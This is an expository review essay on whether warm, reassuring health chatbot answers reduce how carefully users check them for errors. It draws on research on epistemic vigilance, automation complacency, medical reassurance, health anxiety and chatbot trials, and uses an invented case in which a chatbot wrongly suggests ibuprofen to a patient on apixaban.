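# Reassuring chatbot answers and how carefully users check them: the case of health information

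## What the question is and the terms it needs

AI chatbots such as ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude answer questions about symptoms, medicines and test results in ordinary conversation. Their answers are fluent and often kind, and a worried person may well feel better after reading one, but some contain mistakes. The concern is that comfort, or the authoritative tone that comes with it, may make people less likely to notice a mistake or look for one. Evidence comes from research on medical consultations, anxiety, how people supervise automated machines and, more recently, chatbots themselves.

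In a constructed example, a woman of 72 takes apixaban, an anticoagulant (a drug that slows blood clotting), for an irregular heartbeat. Her knee has ached for a week, and she wonders whether she has a clot. One evening she describes all this to a chatbot and mentions the apixaban. It replies sympathetically that an ache on the stairs that eases with rest usually comes from wear in the joint. It also lists the signs that would need a doctor the same day, suggests some gentle exercises, and recommends ibuprofen with food for a few days. The reply relieves her worry, and she goes to bed.

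Nearly all of that is sound, but the ibuprofen is a bad idea. It is a nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drug (NSAID), a type of drug that injures the lining of the stomach and gut, and her blood is slow to clot. The cohort study *Does coprescribing nonsteroidal anti‐inflammatory drugs and oral anticoagulants increase the risk* compared 3,177 UK patients on an anticoagulant alone with 3,177 matched patients who also had an NSAID prescription. The second group had major bleeding at 2.77 times the rate of the first, and gastrointestinal bleeding at about three times the rate. The increase may not be exactly the same for a few supermarket tablets as for a prescription, but there is little doubt that they raise the risk. *Prevention of Gastrointestinal Bleeding in Patients Receiving Direct Oral Anticoagulants*, a review for prescribers, treats avoiding NSAIDs as central to prevention and cites a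 Danish cohort of 51,794 patients in which the combination roughly doubled gastrointestinal bleeding.

The mistake is not unusual. *A Model for Estimating the Risk of Gastrointestinal Bleeding* reports that clinicians tell people on anticoagulants to avoid NSAIDs completely, but it cites an analysis of health records in which 10% of patients on the newer anticoagulants also had an NSAID prescription.

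The ibuprofen line is an *embedded error*, which is a false or unsafe statement, or an omission, in an answer that is otherwise sound and well written. It differs from *false reassurance*, which is reassurance that the person's actual condition does not justify. The woman is right to feel calmer about her knee, because it is harmless, but the ibuprofen line could still put her in danger.

### The claim as a chain

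Put in terms of the example, the claim has four links:

1. The answer lowers her anxiety.
2. Lower anxiety, or the authoritative tone, reduces how closely she examines the answer.
3. She therefore misses the error.
4. She acts on it and takes the ibuprofen.

Any of these can fail while the others hold. The answer might not calm her, and a list of danger signs read at eleven at night could make her more anxious. *Laypeople's Use of and Attitudes Toward Large Language Models and Search Engines* (Mendel, Singh and colleagues, 2025) provides some evidence that chatbot answers are less upsetting than search results. In its survey, 281 people who had used both for health questions reported fewer negative feelings after chatbot answers. But they were recalling past use, in early 2024, and nobody measured their anxiety before and after an answer. Their positive feelings about chatbot answers were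 higher than for search, but still below the middle of the scale.

The second link contains two claims. The first is that the answer calms her, and being calm makes her read less critically. The second is that the answer sounds expert, which makes her read less critically however she feels. An experiment showing that confident wording lowers scrutiny would support the second claim without testing the first. Calm could also make her more careful, since a frightened person may seize on the first plausible remedy, while a calmer one may have the patience to read the leaflet in the box.

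At the third link, people can miss errors for reasons unrelated to vigilance. If the woman has never heard that ibuprofen and apixaban interact, she can study the answer for an hour, in any mood, and find nothing wrong with it. More generally, Zhou, Tu and colleagues (2026) note in *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"* that people seeking health information often lack the medical knowledge to verify a chatbot's output. So a missed error is weak evidence of lowered scrutiny. The test is whether she would have caught the error, or asked somebody, if the same content had come in a cooler tone or left her less relieved.

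The last link can break simply because there is no ibuprofen in the house or a pharmacist asks what else she takes. Even if she does take it, most people in her position who take a few tablets will not bleed, so they rarely learn from experience that the advice was wrong. If her knee also improves, the chatbot will seem to have been right.

### Vigilance

*Vigilance* here means a user's readiness to question an answer, shown by whether she notices errors and whether she consults other sources. The word has two histories, which suggest different reasons why a user's vigilance might drop.

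*Epistemic Vigilance* (Sperber, Clément and colleagues, 2010), a work of philosophy and psychology, argues that humans have a set of cognitive mechanisms directed at the risk of being misinformed by others. It compares this vigilance to walking down a crowded street, where people stroll without fear of collision because everyone keeps half an eye on everyone else and pays more attention when somebody lurches. Vigilance in this sense is the opposite of blind trust, but it is compatible with ordinary trust and does not mean suspicion.

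Vigilance also takes effort, and Sperber and colleagues expect people to put very little effort into being vigilant about information that does not matter to them. They use this point against well-known work by the psychologist Daniel Gilbert, who held that people automatically accept what they are told and only afterwards, if at all, reject it. In one of his experiments, participants read invented statements about Hopi words, each followed by a signal that it was true or false. When the experimenters distracted participants during the signal, they tended to remember false statements as true. Sperber and colleagues reply that the meaning of those words did not matter to the participants. When other researchers used statements whose falsity would have had consequences, automatic acceptance disappeared.

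Information about her own body and tablets is highly relevant to the woman with the sore knee, so on this theory she should already be somewhat vigilant as she reads. The claim about comfort must then be that reassurance reduces this vigilance, not simply that people believe whatever is on the screen.

Sperber and colleagues also separate vigilance towards the *content* of a message from vigilance towards its *source*. The woman would be exercising content vigilance if she remembered that the leaflet with her apixaban had a warning about painkillers. Source vigilance is a judgement about whether the speaker is competent and benevolent. Judging both afresh for every topic takes effort, so people often rely on a general impression. A chatbot's style could feed that impression, with *warmth* (friendly, caring wording, considered separately from the facts in the answer) suggesting benevolence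 and confident wording suggesting competence, but neither affects whether ibuprofen is safe with apixaban. Applying the theory to chatbots extends it, because Sperber and colleagues were writing about human speakers, whose interests may give them a motive to deceive, and a chatbot can get a drug interaction wrong without anything resembling a motive.

The second history comes from human factors, the study of how people work with machines, where vigilance means continuing to monitor a system that is nearly always right. Vigilance can fail through *automation complacency*, when an operator checks the machine too seldom, or *automation bias*, when an operator lets the machine's output replace their own judgement. *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation* (Parasuraman and Manzey, 2010) reviewed the experiments on both and found that complacency occurs when people have several tasks at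 once and the manual ones compete with the automated one for attention.

A woman reading one answer in bed is not in a control room, so the finding about workload may not apply to her, but the finding about the machine's reliability probably does. If her last twenty questions got good answers, checking the twenty-first seems like wasted effort, and usually it would be. People are not foolish to check a reliable source less, and doing so harms them only when the error is in the part they skipped. Because this can explain a missed error without any effect of kindness or relief, anyone who wants to blame comfort has to rule out the user's experience of a system that usually works.

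### Trust, agreement, verification and error detection

Studies in this area measure different things but often call them all trust or reliance. Four of these things need separate names. *Trust* is a user's stated attitude to the system. *Agreement* is ending up with the same answer as the chatbot, right or wrong. *Verification* is consulting another source before accepting an answer. *Error detection* is noticing that a particular statement is wrong. The following five versions of the woman's evening are invented, as the original case was.

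| What she does | Trust | Agrees on ibuprofen | Verifies | Detects the error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Thinks little of chatbots, but is sore and tired and takes the tablets | Low | Yes | No | No |
| Thinks highly of the chatbot, rings a pharmacist out of habit, and hears that she must not take them | High | No | Yes | No, the pharmacist does |
| Remembers the warning in her leaflet, ignores that one line and follows the rest | High | No | No | Yes |
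| Looks up knee pain on a general health site, which also recommends ibuprofen, and takes it | Either | Yes | Yes | No |
| Skips the tablets because ibuprofen upsets her stomach | Either | No | No | No |

An experimenter who recorded only agreement would mistake the woman with the delicate stomach for a careful reader, and one who recorded only trust would count the woman who rang the pharmacist as at risk, though she was safe. Agreement is also hard to interpret because users should agree with correct answers. More agreement is a problem only when the answer is wrong, and accepting a wrong AI answer is called *overreliance*.

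Research on automation has long examined the gap between attitude and behaviour, and Zhou and colleagues extend this work to health chatbots. In their experiment with 500 people, a structured explanation of the risks lowered trust in chatbots for health information, compared with a generic disclaimer, but did not make people more confident about when to rely on one. People can also feel better after an answer without trusting it more. Those surveyed by Mendel and colleagues felt less bad after chatbot answers than after search results, yet rated the two about equally trustworthy.

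### Two kinds of checking

"Checking" can mean two things here. The woman can check the answer by reading the leaflet, ringing the pharmacist or looking up the interaction. She can also check herself, by pressing her knee, comparing her calves in the mirror and asking the chatbot again whether it is sure this is not a clot. The second pattern is familiar to anxiety researchers. They use the term *reassurance seeking* for when people ask again for confirmation that something they fear is not true, and feel relief that soon fades.

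A soothing answer might leave her with no wish to open the leaflet but, once the relief wears off, a strong wish to be soothed again. A researcher reading a log of her conversations might take her many follow-up questions for vigilance, even though all of them could be about the clot and none about the ibuprofen. The kind of reassurance may also matter, since an answer can lower worry with warmth and general statements (*affective reassurance*) or by explaining what the symptom is and what to do (*cognitive reassurance*).

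The same ambiguity affects survey data. Some people who say they saw a doctor after asking a chatbot went to check its answer. Others went because the answer recommended it or because they still had symptoms.

### How many people ask

Zhou and colleagues cite a finding that 32% of US adults had used chatbots for health information in the past year. The figure comes from the *Tracking Poll on Health Information and Trust* (KFF, 2026), for which KFF, a US health policy organisation, surveyed 1,343 adults between 24 February and 2 March 2026. It covers both physical and mental health. For physical health alone, the figure was 29%, and 16% of adults had used AI to help decide whether to seek care.

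Other polls give similar figures, with differences partly due to date and wording. A survey of more than 5,500 people in late 2025 by West Health (2026) and Gallup found that one in four adults had used AI for health information or advice. The newest figures are from *From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health* (Kikuchi, Pasquini and Yam, 2026), a Pew Research Center survey of 3,488 adults in June 2026. It found that 34% ever use chatbots for at least one of eight health reasons, and 25% use them to work out what is causing symptoms. Frequent use is growing quickly. A later poll by KFF (2026), from May, found that monthly use was 29%, up from 17% in June 2024.

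The woman in the example is not a typical user. Kikuchi and colleagues found that only 17% of people aged 65 and over use chatbots for these purposes, compared with 44% of those under 30. Since mostly older people take anticoagulants, the group most exposed to this particular interaction is also the least likely to ask a chatbot about it, though younger people can have dangerous interactions too.

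In the Pew survey, 47% of users called the information extremely or very helpful and 48% called it somewhat helpful. They rated accuracy lower. Healthcare Dive reported that in an earlier Pew survey, in April, only 18% rated chatbots extremely or very accurate on health. KFF found that 69% of people who had asked AI about their physical health trusted it at least a fair amount to provide reliable health information, compared with 18% of those who had not. Using chatbots may build trust, or people who already trust them may simply be more likely to use them.

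The polls provide much less information about checking. KFF found that 58% of those who had asked about physical health later followed up with a doctor or other provider, but they may have started taking a medicine before then. In the May poll, 56% of all adults and 69% of monthly users felt confident that they could tell true from false in chatbot health information, but the poll didn't test whether they could. KFF suggests that such confidence may explain why few users of social media or AI validate what they read. However, it asked only people who get health information from social media about consulting other sources.

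## Affective and cognitive reassurance in medical consultations

Research on how doctors reassure patients is decades older than chatbots. One theory from that research closely resembles the second link in the chain, where comfort makes a person pay less attention to what she is told.

### Coia and Morley's model

Coia and Morley (1998), in *Medical reassurance and patients' responses*, drew on studies of persuasion to argue that doctors lower worry by two different routes. Pincus, Holt and colleagues (2013), in *Cognitive and affective reassurance and patient outcomes in primary care*, set out the argument before testing it:

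1. The doctor is kind, seems confident and tells the patient not to worry. This affective reassurance works through quick impressions, and worry falls at once.
2. The relief fades. When the symptom returns at home the doctor is not there, and the patient has learned nothing that would help her deal with it.
3. Cognitive reassurance takes longer, because the patient has to follow an explanation. But it changes what she believes about the symptom, so the effect lasts, and she manages better on her own.
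4. The two kinds exclude each other. Once the doctor has comforted her, the patient lacks the motivation or the capacity to process an explanation.

Holt and Pincus (2016), in *Developing and testing a measure of consultation-based reassurance*, add that, according to this theory, affective reassurance makes patients dependent on the doctor, which is close to what anxiety researchers call reassurance seeking.

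The fourth step is the closest clinical precedent for the worry about chatbots. If the sympathetic opening of the reply settles the woman's fear of a clot, she has less reason to think hard about the lines on exercises and painkillers. But Coia and Morley had in mind a patient who misses the benefit of a correct explanation. Their model does not predict whether a reader who skims a wrong recommendation would accept it without question or barely take it in.

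"Motivation or capacity" also covers two different things. A comforted patient may well be less motivated to listen, since the problem seems to be over, but it is harder to see why she would be less able to. Belton, Birkinshaw and Pincus (2022), in *Patient-centered consultations for persons with musculoskeletal conditions*, hold that high anxiety impedes a patient's ability to process information, in which case comfort should increase capacity. The net effect on how well she takes in information could therefore be positive or negative, and laboratory experiments on mood test it more directly than studies in clinics do.

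### The 2013 review

Pincus and colleagues looked for primary care studies that measured what practitioners did in a consultation and then followed the patients. They wanted patients for whom reassurance was appropriate, such as people with back pain or irritable bowel syndrome who needed no further tests. Most of the studies they found, however, had recruited a mix of primary care patients. From 16,059 abstracts they kept 16 studies and rated eight of them high quality. The samples and measures differed too much to pool, so they reported counts of studies and no overall estimate of effect size.

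Eight studies linked cognitive reassurance to better results straight after the consultation, such as higher satisfaction and fewer concerns. Seven linked it to improved symptoms at follow-up, and three to less use of health care. The immediate results for affective reassurance were inconsistent, and three high-quality studies (by Fassaert and colleagues, Little and colleagues, and Shaw and colleagues) linked it to worse results later.

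| Study | What counted as affective | Later result | What counted as cognitive | Later result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fassaert: 263 Dutch patients with minor illnesses | Active listening | Felt slightly worse at two weeks | Clear explanation with a good prognosis | Better health and mood at two weeks |
| Little: 661 patients of UK general practitioners | A doctor who knows the patient and her emotional needs | More symptoms at one month, but fewer referrals | A clear explanation, definite and positive about the outlook | Fewer symptoms at one month |
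| Shaw: 83 US patients with new back pain | Building rapport, drawing the patient out | More pain, poorer function and less return to work | Information about the condition, treatment and lifestyle | No link with recovery |

The affective measures in the table are listening, familiarity and rapport, which most people would call good medicine. None of them is a doctor telling a patient not to worry. Two of the cognitive measures include optimism about the outlook, which in Little's study had to be "definite and positive". Pincus and colleagues counted confidence as affective when it came without specific information, so confident good news with an explanation counted as cognitive. The chatbot's reply about the knee would score on both kinds of measure. The review is therefore a poor guide to whether a confident manner is harmless.

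One high-quality study doesn't fit the pattern. Gilbert and Hayes followed 155 women over 65 who had seen nurse practitioners. Approving remarks from the nurse were associated with improvement in the presenting problem four weeks later, while lifestyle advice, which the review classifies as cognitive, was associated with less improvement.

### Why the associations may not be causal

Patients who are frightened or in a lot of pain probably get more sympathy from their doctors, and will probably also be worse a month later, whatever the doctor does. Pincus and colleagues accept that they therefore cannot know whether affective reassurance raised or lowered the chance of a poor outcome. It may even have helped patients who would otherwise have done worse.

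The usual remedy is to adjust for how ill patients were at the start, which in effect compares patients who began in a similar state. Fassaert and Little both did this. Shaw found no significant correlation between pain at the start and the way patient and practitioner talked, but a study of 83 patients could easily miss a real correlation. These checks make the simplest explanation, that sicker patients get more sympathy, less likely. They don't account for impressions the doctor formed that the questionnaire didn't capture, such as a hunch that a patient's back will be slow to heal.

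Another difficulty is that studies often rely on patients to report what the doctor did. Stewart and colleagues studied 315 Canadian patients. Among those who felt they had found common ground with their doctor, 4.1% later had diagnostic tests, compared with 25.4% of the others. But the researchers' coding of audio recordings of the consultations did not significantly predict later care or recovery. Perhaps the patient's impression is what matters, or perhaps people who are getting better think more highly of their doctors.

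Two later cohort studies used Holt and Pincus's questionnaire, which splits affective reassurance into *relationship building* (such as showing a genuine interest in the problem) and *generic reassurance* (statements that everything will be fine). The first, *Testing a Model of Consultation-based Reassurance and Back Pain Outcomes* (Holt, Mansell and colleagues, 2017), surveyed 318 people who had visited a UK general practice about back pain in the previous month, and 142 of them replied again three months later. Generic reassurance was associated with less pain at three months and cognitive reassurance with more, the reverse of what the model predicts. With the other kinds of reassurance held equal, a patient at the upper quartile for cognitive reassurance would have about two points more pain on a ten-point scale than a patient at the lower quartile.

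Explanations seem unlikely to make back pain worse. Holt and colleagues suggest that doctors can tell which patients will recover, so they give those patients cheerful messages and spend more time explaining things to patients with complicated cases. If so, the doctor's judgement influenced the results even after adjustment for initial pain, disability and psychological risk, and it could also have influenced the studies in the 2013 review.

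Holt and colleagues also found that generic reassurance was associated with less depression at three months in most patients, but with more depression in those who were anxious, in low mood or fearful about their pain at the start. This would matter for chatbots, since the people who ask them about their health are presumably worried. But the researchers had not measured depression on the same scale at the start, and the pattern was no longer significant when they filled in the missing data statistically.

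*Reassuring Patients With Low Back Pain in Primary Care Consultations* (Simonsen, Jensen and Kongsted, 2021) reports on the second, much larger cohort. It surveyed 2,048 patients of Danish chiropractors within about two days of the visit, when they could still remember it. Higher scores on all four reassurance scales, including cognitive and generic, were associated with slightly lower pain and disability, to a similar degree. Patients in the top quarter for reassurance had between 1.5 and 2.2 times the odds of reporting improvement at two weeks, compared with the bottom quarter. Psychological risk made no clear difference. This is probably the better of the two cohorts, and it shows no sign that warm or generic reassurance does harm, though nearly half of the patients had been in pain for less than a week and many would have recovered anyway.

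### Trials of explanation

Trials avoid the problem of the doctor's judgement when chance decides who receives the explanation. In *Effect of Primary Care-Based Education on Reassurance in Patients*, Traeger, Hübscher and colleagues (2015) combined 14 controlled trials with 4,872 people who had recent back pain. The trials compared patient education with alternatives such as usual care, and most of the evidence was of moderate to high quality. Education lowered measures of fear and worry by 0.21 of a standard deviation in the short term and 0.15 in the long term. Both effects are small, but the long-term effect is only a little smaller, which fits the claim that cognitive reassurance lasts. Practitioners had to educate 17 patients to prevent one later visit about back pain.

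Education was also more reassuring when a physician delivered it than when a nurse or physiotherapist did. This comparison is between trials that also differed in other ways, but it suggests that the effect of an explanation depends partly on who gives it. Cognitive reassurance may therefore not come only from the patient weighing up the content.

In a later randomised trial, Traeger and colleagues compared intensive education with a placebo version for patients with back pain. Pullen, a medical writer, reports in *The Rheumatologist* that the educated patients felt more reassured after a week that nothing serious was causing their pain, and that the education still had an effect on their attitudes to pain at 12 months. Simonsen and colleagues cite the same trial as one of two in which systematic reassurance did not improve patients' outcomes. So explanations can change patients' beliefs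 about their back pain for as long as a year without improving their outcomes.

These trials support the third step of the model. They do not test the fourth, because none of them compared patients whom a doctor had comforted before the explanation with patients who had received no comfort.

### How long relief lasts after a normal result

*Health anxiety* is a lasting tendency to worry about having or getting a serious illness. In *Responses of consecutive patients to reassurance after gastroscopy*, Lucock, Morley and colleagues (1997) measured it in 60 people about to have a camera examination of the stomach. Afterwards, the physician told 50 of them that nothing was seriously wrong, and 49 of those 50 reported feeling reassured. Their worry and their belief that they were ill both fell immediately.

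In the third of patients with the most health anxiety, both had returned almost to their starting levels within 24 hours and were still there a year later. In the middle third the relief largely held, and the least anxious third had not been very worried to begin with. The relapse was strikingly fast, though the groups were small and all the patients saw the same physician.

The result is also difficult for the model to explain. Pincus and colleagues class the explicit exclusion of serious disease as *cognitive* reassurance, and here it was backed by an examination of the stomach, yet for the most anxious patients it lasted less than a day. Lucock and colleagues think that such patients also need to be told what is causing their symptoms, because otherwise they go back to blaming a serious illness. Memory may play a part too. *Biased perception and recall of reassurance in medical patients*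 (Lucock, White and colleagues, 1998) reports preliminary evidence that health-anxious patients perceive and remember the physician's message as less reassuring than the physician thought it was.

Worry may fall after a test for reasons other than the test, since people tend to be most nervous in the waiting room. Randomised trials can isolate the test's effect by comparing people who have it with people who don't. Rolfe and Burton (2013), in *Reassurance After Diagnostic Testing With a Low Pretest Probability of Serious Disease*, combined 14 such trials with 3,828 patients who were unlikely to be seriously ill. Testing did not reduce their worry about illness in the short or long term, but it did slightly reduce later visits. The Incidental Economist, a health policy blog, quotes a comparison by Traeger and colleagues in which doctors would have to test 20 patients to prevent one visit,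 compared with 17 for education.

A normal result seems to reassure people more when they know beforehand what it would mean. In *Effect of providing information about normal test results on patients’ reassurance*, Petrie, Müller and colleagues randomised 92 people with chest pain who were waiting for an exercise test of the heart. Some discussed the meaning of a normal result before the test, some got a pamphlet, and the rest had neither. According to the literature overview *Encounters between medical specialists and patients with medically unexplained physical symptoms*, average reassurance scores afterwards were 42.0 with the discussion, 39.2 with the pamphlet and 35.8 with neither, and the difference was still there a month later.

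The most detailed record of reassurance fading comes from cancer clinics. Stark, Kiely and colleagues (2004), in *Reassurance and the anxious cancer patient*, recorded 190 consultations with 95 people in Leeds whose breast or testicular cancer was in remission. They measured *state anxiety* (how anxious a person feels at that moment) before and after the first consultation, a week later, and just before the second. Doctors offered some form of reassurance in 97% of the consultations. Anxiety fell after the first consultation but was back at its starting level by the second, although some of that rise could be nerves about the coming appointment.

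Coia and Morley's model predicts a larger immediate drop after simple comfort than after explanation. Stark and colleagues found that neither the type nor the amount of reassurance was related to the drop. Differences appeared only later. Among the patients who were most anxious to begin with, those who had heard more unprompted reassurance, such as "you look well" before they had raised any concern, were more anxious by the next appointment. Doctors did not make these remarks more often to anxious patients, so it is less likely that the patients' anxiety prompted them. But the study was observational, and the result depends on a few dozen people.

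### Whether comfort and explanation exclude each other

Doctors do combine affective and cognitive reassurance. In the Leeds recordings, 72% of consultations contained simple reassurance such as "don't worry" and 60% contained an explanation of a symptom, so at least 32% contained both. This does not refute Coia and Morley, whose claim is about what the patient absorbs, because a patient may stop listening at "that's OK" even if the doctor goes on to explain the symptom well.

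Holt and colleagues suggest that affective reassurance might reduce a patient's ability to take in information, or might improve it by building trust. To decide between these predictions, a study would need to vary the affective reassurance, keep the explanation the same, and then ask patients what they remember. None of the consultation studies above did this. Pincus and colleagues left the question open in 2013 and listed patients' recall of information among the outcomes future studies should measure.

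The indirect evidence mostly favours combining affective and cognitive reassurance. Belton and colleagues cite experimental work in which people remembered more after someone had validated their experience of a painful task by acknowledging that the pain was real and the distress normal. They call the evidence promising, which seems about right. Patients interviewed for *Reassurance during low back pain consultations with GPs* (Holt, Pincus and Vogel, 2015) remembered and valued a doctor's kindness, but it was explanations that eased their concerns, so the kindness had evidently not stopped them from listening.

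Pincus's own position has shifted in the same direction. In Belton and colleagues' version of the model, clinicians should listen carefully, build a relationship, validate and explain, all in the same consultation. They are advised to avoid only generic reassurance, such as "trust me, you will be fine", because patients found it patronising and it often turned out to be wrong. So there is very little support for the strong claim that any comfort blocks explanation, but the narrower claim that an empty promise of safety can take the place of an explanation still stands. On this view, it would be harmless for a chatbot to say "that sounds painful, and it makes sense that you're worried", but "I don't think you should worry" could replace an explanation.

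Even the narrower claim does not address whether reassurance makes patients miss mistakes. These studies measured symptoms, worry, satisfaction and use of health care. None of them put a wrong statement into a consultation to see whether patients noticed it. The closest evidence is on adherence, where the results in the 2013 review conflict. In Fassaert's study, patients who were already in a good mood followed their treatment less closely if the doctor had listened actively. Phillips and colleagues found no link between a doctor's sympathy and adherence. In a 1984 study by Stewart, patients whose doctors were more patient-centred reported following their treatment more closely, but a pill count showed no significant link. If comfort reliably made people accept whatever the doctor recommended, adherence should have gone up in all three studies.

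### False reassurance and later help-seeking

Nearly all of the patients discussed so far had nothing seriously wrong with them, so the reassurance was justified, and this affects how researchers score the results. Pincus and colleagues count fewer return visits as a benefit, and Belton and colleagues mention some evidence that people who find a consultation more reassuring seek less help afterwards. Seeking less help is good for a patient with a harmless backache, but it is harmful for a patient whose doctor has missed a tumour, because a return visit is her best chance of having the mistake found.

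Research on cancer "false alarms" comes closest to testing this. *Unintended consequences of an 'all-clear' diagnosis for potential cancer symptoms*, an interview study with primary care patients, notes that nine out of ten people urgently investigated for possible cancer do not have it, so even a small effect on their later behaviour would involve many people. It cites some evidence that an all-clear can delay diagnosis if new cancer symptoms appear.

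*Over-reassurance and undersupport after a 'false alarm'* (Renzi, Whitaker and Wardle, 2015) reviewed that evidence. As the title suggests, comfort is only one possible reason for delay. An over-reassured patient may assume that a new symptom is as harmless as the last one. An undersupported patient may feel that she wasted the doctor's time and hesitate to go back even though she is worried. Only the first patient was reassured too much, and a warmer consultation might well have prevented the second patient's delay.

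The evidence that such delays happen is thin. According to the interview study, it comes mainly from small retrospective studies of people already diagnosed with cancer, and most of these studies were not designed to answer this question. People who have just learned that they have cancer have good reason to search their memories for what went wrong, and an earlier all-clear is an obvious explanation. Research of this kind can also easily miss people who went straight back to the doctor with a new symptom after an all-clear, if that symptom was harmless too.

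Most of these all-clears were also probably correct when the doctor gave them. They became false reassurance only when the patient applied them to a new symptom. The same could happen to the woman with the sore knee. The chatbot was right that her ache was not a clot, but if her calf swells in three months, she may remember the answer and assume it still applies.

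## How health information seeking changes anxiety and later checking

People who look up a symptom at home, unlike patients in a clinic, get information from a source that hasn't examined them. For years the usual concern was that this frightens people. The concern that it might make them too calm is newer and came with chatbots.

### Searching the web about a symptom

In *Do Dr. Google and Health Apps Have (Comparable) Side Effects?*, Jungmann and colleagues (2020) tested how searching affects people while they have symptoms. The 147 participants, nearly all students, first hyperventilated under a standard procedure that brings on bodily symptoms. The researchers then randomly assigned them to google the causes of their symptoms, enter the symptoms into a medical app, or wait. Compared with those who waited, both searching groups had more negative feelings, more anxiety about their health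 and a stronger sense that they needed a doctor, and the app's effects were similar to Google's.

Because people were randomly assigned to search or wait, searching very likely caused the extra anxiety, but it is less clear how. The effects of overbreathing usually pass as breathing returns to normal, so the people who waited could feel them fade, while those who searched spent the time reading and thinking about them. Some of the extra anxiety may have come from paying attention to the body rather than from alarming search results.

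In a much larger study, *Assessment of Diagnosis and Triage in Validated Case Vignettes Among Nonphysicians*, Levine and Mehrotra (2021) found that searching the internet did not raise anxiety. They gave 5,000 people a written description of a patient and recorded their diagnosis, their view of how urgently the patient needed care, and their anxiety, before and after the search. Even before searching, participants judged the urgency correctly in 87% of the emergency cases, though they named the right condition in only 40%.

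The results probably differ because the students were searching about their own health, while the 5,000 people in the larger study were searching about a patient described on paper. Learning that you may have a serious disease is more frightening than learning that a described patient may have it. If that is the reason, the larger study is a poor guide to how searching affects a worried person at home, despite its size.

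Searching about one's own symptoms doesn't always raise anxiety, however. *A randomized controlled trial of online symptom searching* (Martin, Quaye and colleagues, 2019) recruited 300 patients with new, low-urgency symptoms who were waiting to see a clinician in a US emergency department. A third searched with Google's health features, which included a symptom search tool, a third searched with those features switched off, and a third did not search. *eHealth literacy in emergency care* (Paller, Haugen and Großschädl, 2026) reports that anxiety was significantly lower among patients who had not searched or who had the health features, which directed them to physician-approved information. Google helped to run the trial, and the results favoured its own features. Still, they suggest that anxiety depends on what people read as well as on whose symptom it is. A chatbot's reply is a single composed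 explanation, so it probably has more in common with those features than with a page of links.

Surveys suggest that looking up health information online can increase or reduce anxiety. The 2017 review *Web Use for Symptom Appraisal of Physical Health Conditions* describes White and Horvitz's survey of 515 Microsoft employees, in which 38.5% said that online health information had made them anxious and 50.3% said that looking up symptoms had made them less anxious. In a survey of patients waiting for appointments at a gastroenterology clinic, 21% of those who had looked up their symptoms beforehand said that their anxiety had risen, and only 2% said that it had fallen. The review points out that people whose searches had calmed them may not have gone to the clinic, so the survey would have missed them.

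A person's general level of health anxiety seems to matter too. *Rumination as a Mediator Between Intolerance of Uncertainty and Online Health Anxiety* (Apostol, Trifu and colleagues, 2026) summarises research in which people with high health anxiety searched more often and for longer, and felt more distress during and after searching. Similarly, among the gastroscopy patients, the same good news calmed most people, but the reassurance wore off within a day in the most anxious third. An average of no change across thousands of people could therefore include many who felt a little better and a minority who felt much worse.

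### What chatbot users report

People who use chatbots mostly report relief. In *More than Decision Support*, Cao, Ji and colleagues (2026) asked 25 patients in China to keep a diary for four weeks while they dealt with conditions ranging from kidney stones to breast cancer. All 25 described emotional support from chatbots, and more than half of the 587 entries mentioned it.

Much of this relief came from explanations. One woman was often dizzy and became anxious about it. A chatbot suggested low blood pressure and explained why it happens, how to ease it and when to seek care, and she felt reassured. Another, who was about to have a general anaesthetic, wrote that friends comforted her with kind words, while the chatbot offered both comfort and very specific advice. Both women described cognitive reassurance, and the second found it more useful than affective reassurance alone. Patients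 also valued the chatbot's gentle manner. One said that her heart skips a beat when a doctor frowns, and that the chatbot was softer.

A few entries describe the opposite effect. A chatbot told a woman with an inflamed ear that the problem could affect her cranial nerves. This sounded very serious to her, and she decided at once to go to hospital. Her eardrum was perforated, so the alarm may well have helped her. Other patients were more irritated than frightened, either by rambling answers or by advice that contradicted the same chatbot's advice from the day before.

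The diaries cannot show how often chatbots calm people, because Cao and colleagues used no anxiety scale or comparison group, and the average participant was 25 and comfortable with AI. The researchers also paid participants $1.50 for each valid diary entry that recorded a consultation, and nothing for a day without one. This seems reasonable for a diary study, but it means the number of entries doesn't measure how often patients would have consulted a chatbot without payment.

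Ding and Wang (2026), in *Generative Artificial Intelligence (AI)–Assisted Self-Diagnosis and the Patient-Physician Relationship*, interviewed 48 Chinese adults who had asked AI about symptoms. Those who tended to worry about their health said that AI calmed them, and often contrasted it with web searches, which had made them fear that minor symptoms were signs of something catastrophic. Those who tended to put off seeing a doctor said that AI prompted them to act. One said that AI's advice not to delay ended their hope that the problem would go away by itself. If both accounts are typical, chatbots make anxious people calmer and complacent people more concerned, and both effects are desirable.

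Ding and Wang call this *calibrated illness appraisal*. They measured it in a survey of 546 other users, which included questions on whether AI had helped them stay composed and recognise in time when they needed care. The average score was 3.79 out of 5, and people who rated the AI's explanations more highly also scored higher. But "calibrated" here means that users felt their judgement was in proportion, and nobody compared that judgement with a doctor's assessment of the symptom. Someone in the early stages of a heart attack who believed a reassuring answer could therefore get the highest score.

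The direction of cause is also uncertain. In a 2026 survey in Poland, *Generative AI use before medical visits*, people who trusted AI more were less likely to say that it had raised their anxiety (a fairly strong correlation of −0.54). Trusting AI may make its answers more soothing, or frightening answers may make people trust it less. Differences between the answers people received could also produce this correlation.

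### Trials with patients awaiting surgery

Randomised trials can settle some of this, and the most relevant ones come from hospitals. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Comparison of preoperative education by artificial intelligence versus traditional physicians*, studied 75 patients awaiting surgery for urinary stones at a Chinese hospital. Each had a standard consultation with a urologist 12 hours before the operation. The researchers then randomly assigned the patients to three groups of 25, which put their questions to ChatGPT, to Ernie Bot (a chatbot from the Chinese company Baidu) or to a urologist in person. They measured state anxiety using a short questionnaire with a cut-off of 9.5 for high anxiety. The table gives the median scores.

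| Who answered the questions | Before the session | Straight after | 3 hours before surgery | 3 hours after surgery |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ChatGPT | 14 | 10 | 12 | 8 |
| Ernie Bot | 13 | 12 | 14 | 12 |
| Urologist | 14 | 9 | 10 | 6 |

Anxiety fell straight away in all three groups. Every patient received some form of education, so the fall alone does not prove that the chatbots caused it. Answering the questionnaire a second time, or having a quiet half hour, might lower the score a little. The comparison between the two chatbots is more informative because patients were randomly assigned to one or the other, and those who used ChatGPT were clearly less anxious afterwards. What a chatbot writes therefore affects how anxious the reader feels. ChatGPT's answers scored higher than Ernie Bot's for empathy, readability and detail, so we can't tell from this trial which feature of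 the writing was responsible.

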